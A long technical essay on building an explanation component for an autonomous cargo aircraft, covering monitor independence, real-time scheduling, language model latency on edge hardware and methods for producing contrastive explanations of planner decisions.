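*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) sends all information to a "central executive", which contains an explainer and a belief-desire-intention agent. The agent is a program that uses logical reasoning to choose among prepared plans. Its beliefs are what it holds true about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The architecture uses neural networks only for narrower tasks, such as classifying images. To avoid a bottleneck, other components may communicate directly, provided that the central executive receives the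 same information at the same time.

The paper's example is a wheeled robot that inspects drums in a nuclear waste store. On its way to Waypoint B, the robot detects an obstacle and goes to Waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer already has the sensor data, the belief that there was an obstacle and the plan it triggered. The paper leaves implementation to future work, so it contains no test of how the design would perform with the volume of data an aircraft produces.

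Winikoff instead gives each component its own recorder and its own explainer, because a planner and an image classifier work on different principles and need different records. The operator uses a single interface, which passes each question to the right explainer and filters the answers according to what the operator already knows. The interface can find the right explainer from an index of which component performs which actions, or from labels that components attach to each action when they select it. It can also send the question to every explainer, in which case the irrelevant ones return no answer.

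None of these methods works well when several components share responsibility. In Winikoff's car example, the sensing component decides against braking because another car is close behind, the rules component decides against changing lanes, and the planner chooses to slow down and hit the obstacle. He proposes putting references in the answers. If a rule fired because of something the video software reported, the answer points to the video software's explainer, and the interface sends the follow-up question there.

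A central record makes it easier to trace a cause from one component to another, but a single fault can destroy the whole account of a flight. Making the monitor depend on the central executive in any way would also be a mistake, because the monitor exists to catch the executive's errors. The architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues describe consists of sensors, actuators and the central executive, with no separate monitor, so it doesn't show how to keep a monitor independent.

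For the cargo aircraft, two recorders are a reasonable compromise, one for the control software, including the estimator and the planner, and one for the monitor. Both label every entry with the time and control-cycle number, so the explainer can match the planner's request for 12 metres per second to the filter's output of 10. A complete record of a flight could be very large, but Winikoff cites techniques that store only key information and can still reconstruct the system's state at any moment. He also suggests separate hardware and encryption to protect the record from tampering, which matters most to the inspector.

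### Reading the record or questioning the planner

An explainer that only reads a recorder cannot disturb the software it explains. Winikoff considers this arrangement cleaner but notes that it may require far more storage. If the explainer can also run the software, it can generate some of the information that was not recorded when a question arrives. For instance, to explain why an image classifier missed a pedestrian, it might run the classifier on slightly altered versions of the same image.

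In Luckcuck and colleagues' account, the type of question determines whether the explainer only reads or also triggers the agent's reasoning. Reading is enough to explain a past action. To answer "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?", the explainer must trigger the agent's reasoning to find out what prevents the plan. In their example, the explainer instructs the agent to go to X, the agent tries to carry out the plan, and the failure shows that X is too close to a storage drum. They call this a dry run, but their account only covers an instruction that fails. If an operator were mistaken and X was permitted, a robot built exactly as described might drive there.

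The cargo aircraft avoids this risk if the explainer queries a copy of the planner that isn't connected to the controls. Pinto's system in *An Open and Modular Architecture for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* has a similar feature for a different purpose. To predict the effects of a situation, it creates a second knowledge store and projects the state forward there, without changing the first.

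In other respects Pinto's architecture suits an explainer less well. Its modules exchange messages over a shared virtual bus, because he believes designers generally cannot fix the flow of information in advance. No group of modules may be isolated from the others. Engineers could easily add an explainer to such a system, but they would struggle to show that it could never send a message to the planner. This is much easier to show if the explainer has no connection to the planner.

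### On board or on the ground

A ground-based explainer cannot slow the aircraft's processors or overwrite their memory, and it can use a much more powerful computer. However, the radio link can delay its answers. If a full copy of the decision state is 200 kilobytes and the link carries 100 kilobits per second, the transfer takes 16 of the 20 seconds allowed for a hard question. The aircraft should therefore send the copy as soon as it makes a decision, without waiting for a question.

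The explainer does not need to be on board to handle a lost link, because the remote operator cannot ask questions until contact returns. The aircraft only has to store what it would have sent and transmit it then. Air traffic controllers, however, speak to the aircraft over its own radio and expect a reply within seconds, so the aircraft should carry a short prepared statement for them. The rest of the explainer can be on the ground, as long as the ground copy of the planner is the same version as the one in flight.

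### What a proof about the agent covers

Luckcuck and colleagues favour a belief-desire-intention agent partly because engineers can verify its decisions mathematically. If they write the agent in the GWENDOLEN language, the Agent Java PathFinder tool can exhaustively check the program that will run in operation. It looks for any possible run that violates a stated property, such as that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. The check happens before the agent is used, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

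For the cargo aircraft, engineers might prove that the agent never selects an airport it believes to be out of reach. Such a proof would be valuable because test flights cannot cover every combination of beliefs. It would also give an inspector a reliable answer about what the aircraft will never choose to do.

However, the proof concerns the agent's beliefs, which can be false. If a broken fuel gauge indicates a leak that does not exist, a verified agent will still divert. The result also depends on which inputs the engineers modelled and whether they chose the right property to prove. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating the properties into ordinary language so that people without a background in logic can compare them with the requirements. The proof would not establish that 0.80 is the right probability of a leak, that the software meets its deadlines on the flight computer, or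 that the explainer reports the agent's reasons correctly. If the engineers later modify the agent so that an explainer can trigger its reasoning, they have to verify it again.

### Checking the judgement behind a safe action

The monitor would not flag a mistaken diversion, because a flight to B is physically safe. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of mistake in drones that use language models. A cognition envelope is a separate check that compares a model's decision with outside evidence and can stop the drone from acting on that decision.

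They built one for drones that search for missing people. When a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a pair of broken glasses, GPT-4o describes the object, rates its relevance to the missing person, proposes areas to search next and decides whether a human should review the plan. A conventional program then divides the region into small cells and estimates how likely the person is to be in each. It multiplies a number for whether the person could have walked there in the time available by a number for how strongly people like them are drawn to features such as trails and roads.

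The envelope checks a proposed area's rank among all areas and its score as a fraction of the best area's score. It accepts an area that does well on both measures, alerts a human to one that does moderately well on either, and rejects the rest. The thresholds loosen when the probabilities are spread almost evenly. A second check limits the time and battery power a plan may use.

The team tested the system on ten search scenarios, half of them based on real incidents, varying the clue, the conditions and the time since the last sighting. When clues were within the expected search area, the envelope approved 53% of the plans, sent 43% to a human and rejected 5%. When clues were in remote places, it approved 26%, sent 30% to a human and rejected 44%. The check therefore responds to how plausible a plan is. The experiment cannot show how often the check was right, because the fictional missing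 people had no known location and a clue in an unlikely place might still be the most useful one in the search.

Those figures come from runs in which the program estimated the probabilities without using the clue. When it used the clue, approvals rose in both groups. But the program uses the clue only if the language model has rated it at least moderately relevant. If the model wrongly links an abandoned boot to the missing person, the probabilities near the boot rise, and the program becomes more likely to approve the model's plan to search there. GPT-4o rejected all the irrelevant clues in these tests, so the problem did not arise, but Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping evidence can introduce confirmation bias.

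A similar check on the fuel diagnosis should not use the left gauge reading or the 0.80 as inputs. It could use the roll trim, which the estimator has not used. Judging by the drone experiments, the check would have to run outside the fast control loops. In those experiments, the probability program ran on a large server and needed an average of three seconds for a region of about one square kilometre and a minute for one of about 66 square kilometres. A decision about a diversion leaves time for a check lasting several seconds, but avoiding terrain may not.

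### The data flow for the cargo aircraft

The control software and the monitor receive sensor data separately, and the monitor has its own source for critical quantities such as height. The control software sends each command to the monitor, which passes it on, adjusts it or replaces it with one from the trusted backup. Only the monitor's output reaches the engine and control surfaces.

The control software and the monitor write to their recorders over one-way connections. Whenever the decision changes, the aircraft takes a snapshot, a time-stamped copy of the decision state that nobody can alter. It adds the monitor's recent actions and sends both to the ground, where the explainer uses the snapshot to answer questions and does dry runs on its copy of the planner.

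The explainer has one path back to the aircraft, which it may use to request a re-evaluation when a question gives a good reason to test a hypothesis or constraint again. A gate on the aircraft checks that the request has one of a few permitted forms and that requests are not arriving too often, then queues it. The estimator or planner reads the queue when it has spare time. The path carries no flight commands and does not lead to the monitor.

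Hobbs and colleagues chose a similar arrangement for changing the airspace boundary during a flight. They decided that the crew's interface should check a new boundary before sending it to the filter, and that the change should take effect only while the safety pilot is flying. The cargo aircraft has no safety pilot, so its gate must be on board, where a fault in the ground software cannot disable it.

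The operator's overrides travel separately from questions and answers, and the monitor checks them like any other command. In the Have Leash design, the pilot's link to the control selector should be as reliable as possible, probably with two to four redundant paths. The remote operator should be able to override the diversion even if the explainer has crashed.

When the operator asks about the roll trim, the explainer uses the snapshot to report the readings and the fact that the estimator did not use them. It also sends a request to test the leak hypothesis against the trim. The aircraft continues towards B while the request waits in the queue.

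### Faults to look for in testing

The most informative test of separation is to replay the same recorded sensor data through the flight software twice, once with the explainer disconnected and once with it handling a heavy load of questions while the gate is closed. The commands to the control surfaces should be identical and arrive at the same times. If their content differs, the explainer has some way of writing to control. If only their timing differs, the explainer and control probably share a processor, a memory lock or a network.

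Engineers should then replace the explainer with a program that sends commands and malformed messages over every connection it can find. With the gate open, only valid re-evaluation requests should reach the queue. They should also ask why the aircraft can't return to A when it actually can. If the simulated aircraft begins to turn, the dry run is using the live planner.

Shared sensors can remove most of a monitor's value. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 flight hours and the monitor independently misses one in 1,000 of these. A dangerous command then gets through about once in 10 million hours. If a tenth of the dangerous commands result from a sensor error that also causes the monitor to miss them, one gets through about once in 100,000 hours, 100 times as often. Engineers can find such a dependency by feeding a false height into one sensor at a time. If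 the planner takes the aircraft too low and the monitor approves, both are relying on that sensor. Engineers should repeat the test with errors in the terrain map, the clock and the power supply, which the two programs may share even if their sensors are separate.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a controller or filter may run out of time in a cycle before it sends its data to the recorder. They recommend that engineers measure this on the actual flight hardware and that the system alert the crew when it cannot record. Testers should overload the processor and fill the storage, then ask the explainer about that period. The explainer should report the gap in the record instead of inferring what happened during it.

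Engineers can test whether the explainer attributes actions correctly by making the planner request a descent at 12 metres per second when the filter allows only 10, then asking the explainer why the aircraft is descending slowly. The correct answer gives both figures and the altitude limit. An explainer that attributes the slow descent to saving fuel has omitted the monitor's record.

The last test is to shut down the explainer in the middle of an answer. The aircraft should keep flying with no change in its commands, and an operator's override should still get through.

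## Keeping explanations from delaying action

The cargo aircraft's explainer runs mostly on the ground, but the flight computer still has to copy the decision state and run any re-evaluation that a question triggers. A small drone with a slow radio link may have to run the whole explainer on board. In both cases, engineers need to show that no question can make a control command late. The methods for showing this come from real-time scheduling.

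### The response-time equation

Control software consists of tasks that repeat. A task's period, T, is the time between one start and the next. Its worst-case execution time, C, is the longest it can occupy the processor if nothing interrupts it. Its priority determines whether it runs before other ready tasks. Under preemptive scheduling, a newly ready task immediately interrupts any running task of lower priority. In the example below, each task must finish before its next period begins.

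*A Note on Modeling Self-Suspending Time as Blocking Time in Real-Time Systems* (2016) states that in such a schedule, lower-priority work does not affect higher-priority work. This no longer holds when tasks share a resource that only one can use at a time. *Integrating Schedulability Analysis with UML-RT* (2015) defines blocking, B, as the effect of lower-priority actions on the response time of a higher-priority one.

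A task's worst-case response time, R, runs from the moment it is ready to the moment it finishes. The classical formula, which *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) uses as its baseline, is

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ

The sum covers every task j with a higher priority. The brackets mean "round up", so ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ is the number of times task j can start before the first task finishes. Because R appears on both sides, engineers start with a low guess for R on the right-hand side and keep feeding the result back in until it stops changing.

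Suppose the monitor, the control task and the explainer share one processor. The monitor runs every 10 milliseconds (ms) and takes 1 ms each time. The control task runs every 20 ms and takes 5 ms each time. The explainer needs 400 ms of processor time to produce an answer. The monitor has the highest priority and the explainer has the lowest.

Control takes 5 ms to run and the monitor takes 1 ms. The monitor can start only once in the combined 6 ms, so control responds within 6 ms whether or not anyone has asked a question. Computing the answer takes 400 ms and uses only the time left over. In 617 ms, the monitor can start 62 times and control 31 times, which takes 62 + 155 = 217 ms and leaves 400 ms for the answer. The operator therefore waits about 0.6 seconds.

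Low priority alone is not enough when the explainer has to read the decision state. If control updates the state during the read, the explainer may combine old probabilities with new options and describe a decision the aircraft never made. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which keeps other tasks from accessing the data until the reader has finished.

Suppose the lock suspends all switching between tasks, and the explainer holds it for 18 ms. The monitor now takes up to 1 + 18 = 19 ms, nearly twice its period. Control takes up to 5 + 18 + 3 = 26 ms, because the monitor can run three times in that interval, so control misses its deadline too. A lock that guards only the data would not delay a monitor that never reads the data, but control would still take up to 26 ms. Ordinary testing could easily miss the fault, since the worst delay occurs only when the explainer takes the lock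 just before the other tasks are due to start.

The wait can be even longer if a medium-priority video program interrupts the explainer while the explainer holds a data lock, because control then has to wait for the video program too. Under priority inheritance, the explainer temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it, so the video program can't interrupt it. Torroni, Kiziltan and Faldella (2018), in *Blocking time under basic priority inheritance*, call this arguably the best-known protocol for sharing resources in real time, but say that the maximum blocking time is hard to determine because a task may have to wait for several reasons. Priority inheritance would not solve the problem in the example, where 18 ms is already too long.

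The equation also assumes that the software runs tasks in order of priority. ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, doesn't do so reliably by default. According to *ReDAG-RT* (2026), unrelated chains of tasks compete, which increases both blocking and interference, and the framework sets no upper limit on either. A designer who only gave the explainer a low priority in ROS 2 could not count on the 6 ms.

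### Copies, partitions and limits

In a better design, control copies the decision state and the explainer reads the copy. If the state is 200 kilobytes, a processor that moves a gigabyte per second can copy it in 0.2 ms. Control then needs 5.2 ms and responds in 6.2 ms, with no blocking. The explainer's answer takes 629 ms instead of 617 ms.

In double buffering, control writes to one copy while the explainer reads the other. This works only if the explainer finishes before control needs that copy again. In the example, control writes every 20 ms, but interruptions from the monitor and control can stretch the explainer's 18 ms of reading to about 32 ms. The designer therefore needs a third buffer, so that the explainer can keep one copy until it finishes reading while control alternates between the other two. This takes only 200 kilobytes of extra memory.

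Engineers should check what "lock-free" means in a given protocol before relying on it. *LEFT-RS* (2025) presents a lock-free protocol for sharing data on multicore processors, but its response-time analysis includes a term for blocking.

Copying removes the wait for data, but it cannot stop a faulty explainer from running at the wrong priority or overwriting control's memory. Aircraft designers guard against both faults with partitions. ARINC 653, a standard for avionics software, gives each partition its own memory and fixed windows in a repeating timetable. A 20 ms timetable might give the monitor two windows of 1 ms, control one of 5.2 ms, and the explainer two of 4 ms. The operating system stops the explainer when its window ends, even mid-task. With 8 ms in every 20, the explainer needs 50 rounds, or about a second, to produce the answer. It could finish in 0.6 seconds if it used all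 the spare time, and its windows go unused when nobody asks a question.

The designers also need to limit queries. In the first version of the example, the monitor uses 10% of the processor and control uses 25%, which leaves 65% for the explainer. If each answer needs 400 ms of processor time, questions queue up if they arrive faster than about one every 0.6 seconds. One operator will not type that fast, but a single question can require many computations. To answer "What would change your mind?", the explainer may have to evaluate one plan after another. The 20-second deadline gives it 13 seconds of processor time, enough for 32 evaluations of 400 ms each. It should then stop and report the best result it has found.

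### Interference between cores

Running the explainer on a separate processor takes it out of the control software's schedule, but the processor adds weight, uses power and needs a connection that engineers must test. A second core on the same chip is cheaper, but cores usually share memory and the pathways to it. When the explainer moves a lot of data, the control software may have to wait for memory even though it has its own core.

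The response-time equation accounts for this contention only through longer execution times. If the explainer's memory traffic tripled the execution times of both other tasks, control would need 15 ms plus three runs of the monitor at 3 ms each, for a total of 24 ms. Control would then miss its deadline, even though the explainer holds no lock and runs on another core. Language models can cause heavy memory traffic because a typical model reads most of its stored weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes.

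EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) uses "interference channel" to mean a platform property through which programs on different cores can affect each other. Under this guidance, the manufacturer identifies these channels and verifies that its countermeasures work. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is the American counterpart. Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview*, a vendor's summary, describes the two as substantially identical and traces both to a 2016 position paper. Neither document is compulsory, but a manufacturer that departs from EASA's must show an equivalent level of safety.

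Under the guidance, a manufacturer may verify each program separately if it demonstrates robust time partitioning and similar protection for memory and other shared resources. Time partitioning is robust if no program can exceed its allotted execution time, however busy the other cores are. Without these protections, programs that still interfere with one another need testing together in their final configuration, so every new version of the explainer's language model could require another timing test of the control program.

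### How long language models take on small computers

The 400 ms in the example is an assumption. In 2025 and 2026, several groups timed language models on Jetson Orin boards, small Nvidia computers common in drones and robots. The tasks differ too much to rank the results, but the times show how fast an onboard explainer might be.

*LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta et al., 2026) uses one small model both to guide a drone and to describe what its camera sees. *DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong et al., 2026) adds a small language model to self-driving software to answer questions and comment on the car's actions. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu et al., 2026) uses a language model to suggest how much room a drone should leave around each type of obstacle.

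Three more tests involved longer reasoning or more text. In *LMMR* (2026), a server selected evidence for 192 questions and a Jetson generated the answers. *DynaHMRC* (2026) timed a model that coordinates a team of robots. The system in *KLDrive* (2026) answers detailed questions about driving scenes, often in several steps.

| Source | Output | Time on Jetson Orin |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | One guidance command | 0.05 s |
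| Williams and colleagues | One to three sentences about the scene | 0.15–0.16 s |
| Aghajanzadeh and colleagues | Driving plan without language | 0.035 s |
| Aghajanzadeh and colleagues | Driving plan with language | 0.17 s |
| Cai and colleagues | Safety margin for one type of obstacle | 0.8 s |
| Cai and colleagues | Comparison models that process the image directly | 2.8–7.6 s |
| *LMMR* | Answer from selected evidence | 1.9–2.3 s, including selection on a server |
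| *DynaHMRC* | About 335 tokens on average | 12.4 s on average, range 6.5–20.1 s |
| *KLDrive* | Answer about a driving scene | 57 s on average |

Much of the difference comes from the size of the model and the length of its output. The model in *DynaHMRC* has four billion parameters and generates 27 tokens per second, so generating 335 tokens takes up almost all of its 12.4 seconds. At that speed, a 40-token answer would take about 1.5 seconds, plus the time to process the prompt. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) gives formulas that predict both times on a Jetson Orin from the numbers of input and output tokens. Designers can therefore meet a deadline by limiting the answer's length in advance.

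The fastest figures need some care because the sentences behind them must have been very short. Williams and colleagues found that processing the image and prompt takes up 94% of the time their model needs to produce a guidance command, and that each extra token adds only 1.4 ms. But three sentences took just 15 ms longer than one, which is enough time for only about ten more tokens.

Williams and colleagues also report that the board can issue 19.74 commands a second while producing 6.67 descriptions a second. Each command takes 50.65 ms and each description 150 ms, so either job alone would fill every second. The board can therefore keep up both rates only by running the two jobs at once, and each may then slow the other down. If it ran one job at a time and could not interrupt a description, a command might wait 150 ms before starting. Williams and colleagues recommend that commands always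 go first and that descriptions never block them. Engineers who adopt this policy should measure how long commands take while the model is also writing descriptions.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues trained a planner that can work without its language model. Running the language model at every step slows their system from 28.5 plans a second to 5.8. In a full set of simulated routes, the driving score was 96.07 without the language model and 96.03 with it. A vehicle built this way could switch off the language model when time is short and lose little or no driving quality.

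A Jetson board is poorly suited to answering the hardest questions. Questions that took *KLDrive* 57 seconds on the Jetson took 1.26 seconds on a workstation's graphics processor, which supports putting the cargo aircraft's explainer on the ground. But the radio link can cancel this advantage. Cai and colleagues' link carried about 100 kilobits per second, and a single photograph takes 8 seconds to send at that rate. Commercial models then needed another 1.6 to 2.8 seconds to reply. The cargo aircraft avoids most of this delay by sending its decision state before anyone asks.

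Remote models are not always quick either. For drone landing decisions, *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) reports average response times from 3.8 seconds for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 25.8 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5. A model on a local device averaged 8.6 seconds. In *DrivingBench* (2026), newer language models drove a real Toyota Corolla that kept moving while they reasoned. The median time to a new motion command still ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. Even with Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between the camera image and the command based on it.

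An explainer can find its reasons without a language model. In *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026) controlled a simulated drone with a logic program that produces a proof along with each action, so the reason is available as soon as the decision is. Each reasoning step took 1.24 to 1.32 seconds on a laptop. They consider this delay acceptable for deliberate tasks, but possibly too long for threats such as falling debris, which require a response within milliseconds.

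### Answers in stages

The short first answer that Winikoff proposes can also arrive much sooner than a full one. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) measured the difference with multiple-choice questions about a Brazilian Air Force manual. On a laptop, an eight-billion-parameter model took 2.94 seconds on average to give only the letter of its answer and 44.28 seconds to add a justification of two to four lines. It scored 7 out of 10 without the justification and 5 with it, though ten questions are too few to show that justifying an answer makes it worse. Larger models scored 8 either way.

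A stored reason is faster still. As soon as the cargo aircraft's software chooses B, it can fill in a fixed sentence with the short reason to announce before turning, which takes no language model and almost no processor time. The explainer can give the expected fuel at each airport later, once it has worked it out.

Cai and colleagues also use stored results. Their language model assesses each type of obstacle once, and the drone reuses that assessment when it sees the same type again. Stored assessments covered every obstacle in 20 simulated flights through a town, so the flights show that storage works for familiar cases but did not test what happens when the drone has to wait 0.8 seconds for a new assessment. If the model's output is malformed, the drone uses a cautious default margin, but an explainer has no equivalent default.

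For a question with no stored answer, the explainer should immediately estimate how long it will need. Suppose the operator asks about a slower flight to A, and the dry run requires eight evaluations of 400 ms each. On the shared processor in the example, these take about 5 seconds, and the explainer can report this. If an earlier question is still running, it adds the remaining time. When the estimate exceeds the deadline, the explainer should report when the result will be ready instead of trying to meet the deadline: "Not evaluated yet. Result in about 40 seconds. A stays within reach for another four minutes." Including the time left to reach A lets the operator judge whether the result is worth waiting for.

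### The operator's time and the act-first rule

The operator also needs time to hear the answer, judge it and respond. At an assumed speaking rate of 150 words a minute, hearing a 25-word answer takes 10 seconds. Shortening the answer helps more than cutting the computation from 600 ms to 300 ms, which makes little difference to an exchange this long.

Delseny and colleagues argue that an operator who must suddenly take control needs to know why control was transferred, what the backup strategy is meant to do and which actions are available. They argue that the operator does not need to understand the model's internal logic, and that trying to may even be counterproductive when they must react quickly. For a driver supervising an automated car, they rank reaction time well above a complete explanation, and suggest displaying the threats and the planned path directly in the driver's view.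 These recommendations are expert judgement and need to be tested in trials with operators.

These times lead to a simple rule. The system should act first, and explain afterwards, whenever

time to harm < answer time + human response time

Time to harm means the time left in which an action can still prevent the harm, so it runs out before the collision happens or the tank empties. The system should use the shortest plausible value for it and the longest plausible values for the other two. It should also record all three, because a system that overestimated the urgency could avoid every question, and an inspector must be able to detect this.

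Suppose the cargo aircraft is 25 seconds from passing dangerously close to another aircraft, and an avoiding climb takes 15 seconds to create enough distance. The climb must therefore start within 10 seconds. The stored reason reaches the operator in 3 seconds, and the operator needs perhaps 12 more to understand it and respond, for a total of 15. The aircraft therefore climbs at once instead of waiting for a response. Faster software would not change this, because the operator's 12 seconds alone exceed the 10 available. These times are assumptions, and a real design would need measured ones.

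Waiting is sometimes dangerous because a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air while people talk. In the fuel case, the aircraft can turn towards B before the discussion because the turn is reversible. An operator who waits too long could still lose the chance to return to A. The requirements allow 300 seconds for discussion and 50 seconds for each hard question, so there is time to answer before the choice becomes final.

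After 250 seconds, there is no longer time for another hard question. The explainer should then tell the operator that the answer would come too late and offer the stored reason, which takes 33 seconds including the operator's reply. After 267 seconds there isn't time for that either, and the operator must decide from the information already on the screen. If no override arrives, the aircraft lands at B.

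## Computing the answer

An explainer with 3 seconds for an easy question and 20 for a hard one can find its answer in several ways. It can read the reason from a record, derive it from rules, or rerun the planner with the operator's alternative. If the deciding software leaves no readable reasons, the explainer can use a simpler model fitted to the software's behaviour or get an account from a language model. A record shows how the aircraft made its decision, while rerunning the planner shows only how the alternative would turn out.

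### Reading the trace

A trace records, in order, what the software sensed, inferred and did. To answer "Why are you diverting?", the explainer works backwards from the turn. The turn is part of the plan to land at B. The software chose that plan because it inferred that flying to A would probably leave less than the required fuel reserve. That inference depends on the leak hypothesis, which depends on the left fuel gauge's reading. The explainer needs only the snapshot and a few lookups, which take milliseconds.

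In a real system the chain has many more links, and the explainer has to choose which to report. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives an exact procedure for belief-desire-intention agents, whose goals and prepared plans form a tree. Some goals need all of their branches, while others need only one, which the agent chooses. To explain an action, the procedure collects the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that allowed it or ruled out other branches, and the agent's preferences among the available branches.

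In Winikoff's example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you do that?" contains six reasons, including that Ann, who keeps coffee in her office, was out, and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The answer to the contrastive question, "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", contains only two reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it prefers to use it. The contrastive answer leaves out every reason the two actions share. Winikoff tested this method on 1,000 randomly generated trees and found that the median contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer exceeded about ten reasons. People in his user study did not always prefer the shorter answer.

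In the cargo aircraft's tree, A and B would be two branches of the goal "land safely". Both need a working engine and clearance to land, so the filter removes those conditions and leaves the reserve condition, which only A fails.

The filter assumes that the operator accepted everything the aircraft did before the action in question. If the operator is actually worried about an earlier, unexplained descent, the answer about B will leave out the conditions that led to that descent. The alternative also has to be in the tree. If nobody wrote a branch for slowing down, the trace contains no reason for rejecting it. The trace also includes the software's mistakes, so the answer will give a falling fuel reading as the reason for the diversion whether or not the gauge works.

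### Answers from proofs

Software written as logical rules can prove that each of its choices follows from the rules and the known facts. Kimbrell and colleagues controlled a drone with such software, written in the logic programming language s(CASP). In each cycle, the program looks for an action that one set of rules suggests and another set permits. It outputs the action and a tree of the rules and facts it used. If the drone does not spray a garden bed, for example, the reason might be the rule against spraying near people and the fact that someone is standing there.

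Actions took 7.5 to 10.9 seconds on average, and reasoning took about 1.3 seconds, or 11% to 18% of that time. Whole missions, such as a delivery or a search for debris, took 23 to 39 seconds. An explainer can read a finished proof almost instantly, but answering a question about an action the drone did not choose requires a new query, which would probably take another second or so.

Mota and Sridharan, in *Answer me this*, use similar logic to answer "why not" questions. Their simulated robot arranges objects on a table. When someone asks why it did not put a green mug on a yellow duck, the robot finds the rules that forbid such an action, checks which apply, and answers that the duck has an irregular surface. To explain a belief, the robot finds a rule that leads to the belief, checks that the rule's conditions hold, and repeats this for each condition until no rules are left.

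If this robot finds several explanations, it gives the shortest, and it chooses at random between equally short ones. Choosing at random would be a poor policy for an aircraft, because an operator who asked the same question twice might get two different reasons and conclude that something had changed.

Kimbrell and colleagues describe their drone's decisions as guaranteed to be correct. The guarantee holds only if the facts are right, and the simulator supplied them without sensor error. Two features of the program can also make a valid proof misleading. When no rule suggests an action, the program picks any permitted one, so the proof shows that the action was allowed but gives no purpose for it. The program also treats missing evidence as a missing restriction. In the cargo aircraft, a proof that B is available might rest only on the lack of a closure report, so the explainer should tell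 the operator "no closure reported" instead of "B is open".

### Planning again with the operator's alternative

A trace or proof may contain nothing about an option the planner never examined, but the explainer can then make the planner examine it. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turn the question into a constraint, such as "the plan must include this action", and add it to a copy of the planning problem. The original planner solves the new problem, and a separate program checks the result against the original rules. The user sees the original and new plans side by side with the differences highlighted, and can then question the new plan in the same way.

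The method suits the questions people ask. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three familiar tasks and collected 168 questions, of which 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms.

To measure the added planning time, the researchers generated 840 constrained problems from 12 standard planning problems, including crew schedules for a space station and the movement of crates between depots. They allowed three minutes for most problems and six for the hardest. The median increase was under 4 seconds for each of the 12. Individual changes ranged from 117 seconds slower to 245 seconds faster. A constraint can speed up planning by steering the planner away from a dead end. These figures are changes from the original planning time, so an aircraft whose planner already needs 18 seconds for a route would miss the 20-second deadline if a constraint added 3 seconds.

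The planner found no solution in time for 86 of the 840 problems. It failed most often on the question "Why is this action in the plan, rather than not being used?", with 30 failures in 120 problems, compared with 56 in 720 for the other forms. People also asked this question most often, 75 times out of 168. "Why are you diverting?" has the same form, which is another reason to answer it from the trace.

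Follow-up questions make the problem harder because the constraints accumulate. In a second experiment, Krarup and colleagues added up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems and gave the planner five minutes for each attempt. The planner solved 20 of the 30 problems with all 12 constraints. Users in their trials asked an average of about five questions, and three problems became too hard for the planner before that point.

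Replanning explains what the planning model implies, not how the planner reached its choice, as Krarup and colleagues acknowledge. Faster software would not fix this weakness. If a programming error stopped the aircraft's planner from ever considering A, replanning would still produce a sensible argument against A. The explainer should therefore check the planner's trace first and tell the operator if the comparison was made only to answer the question.

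The planner can also satisfy a constraint without doing what the operator meant. Krarup and colleagues do not yet ensure that the requested action serves any purpose in the new plan. If the operator asks for a period of slow flight, the planner might have the cargo aircraft slow down for a minute and then speed up again. The constraint should specify the economical speed for the whole remaining distance.

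### The fuel comparison between A and B

For "Why B rather than A?", the explainer adds the constraint "land at A" to its copy of the planning problem. If it does this under the leak hypothesis and keeps the reserve as a hard constraint, the planner returns no plan, so the operator can't see what went wrong or by how much. The explainer therefore removes the reserve constraint from the copy, has the planner plan a flight to A, and checks that flight against the original reserve. The method of Krarup and colleagues only adds constraints, but removing one here is safe because the copy cannot fly the aircraft.

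The explainer has to do this under both hypotheses. Suppose the fuel consumed since take-off implies that 1,230 kg remains, but the gauges show 1,110 kg. If there is a leak, the lower figure is right and the aircraft will lose more fuel on the way.

| | A, leak | A, gauge fault | B, leak | B, gauge fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel on board now | 1,110 kg | 1,230 kg | 1,110 kg | 1,230 kg |
| Engine consumption | 900 kg | 900 kg | 600 kg | 600 kg |
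| Further loss through the leak | 150 kg | 0 | 100 kg | 0 |
| Fuel left on landing | 60 kg | 330 kg | 410 kg | 630 kg |
| Margin over the 150 kg reserve | −90 kg | +180 kg | +260 kg | +480 kg |

To find the deciding reason, the explainer changes one thing at a time. If it replaces the leak with a gauge fault, A goes from failing by 90 kg to passing by 180 kg, while B passes in both cases. The answer must therefore name the leak hypothesis. "A is too far away" would mislead the operator, because the aircraft could reach A from the same distance if the gauge were faulty instead.

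A good answer would be: "If there is a leak, we would land at A with 60 kg, which is 90 kg below the reserve. If the gauge is faulty, we would land there with 330 kg, which is above the reserve. We would land at B with the reserve intact either way. I estimate an 80% chance of a leak." An operator who knows something about the gauge can see at once why that knowledge matters.

The explainer should not merge the two cases into an average. The expected fuel at A is 0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 330 = 114 kg, but the aircraft would land with either 60 kg or 330 kg, depending on which hypothesis is true. If the reserve were 100 kg, A would appear acceptable based on the average, despite an 80% chance of landing below the reserve.

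### When the planner finds no alternative

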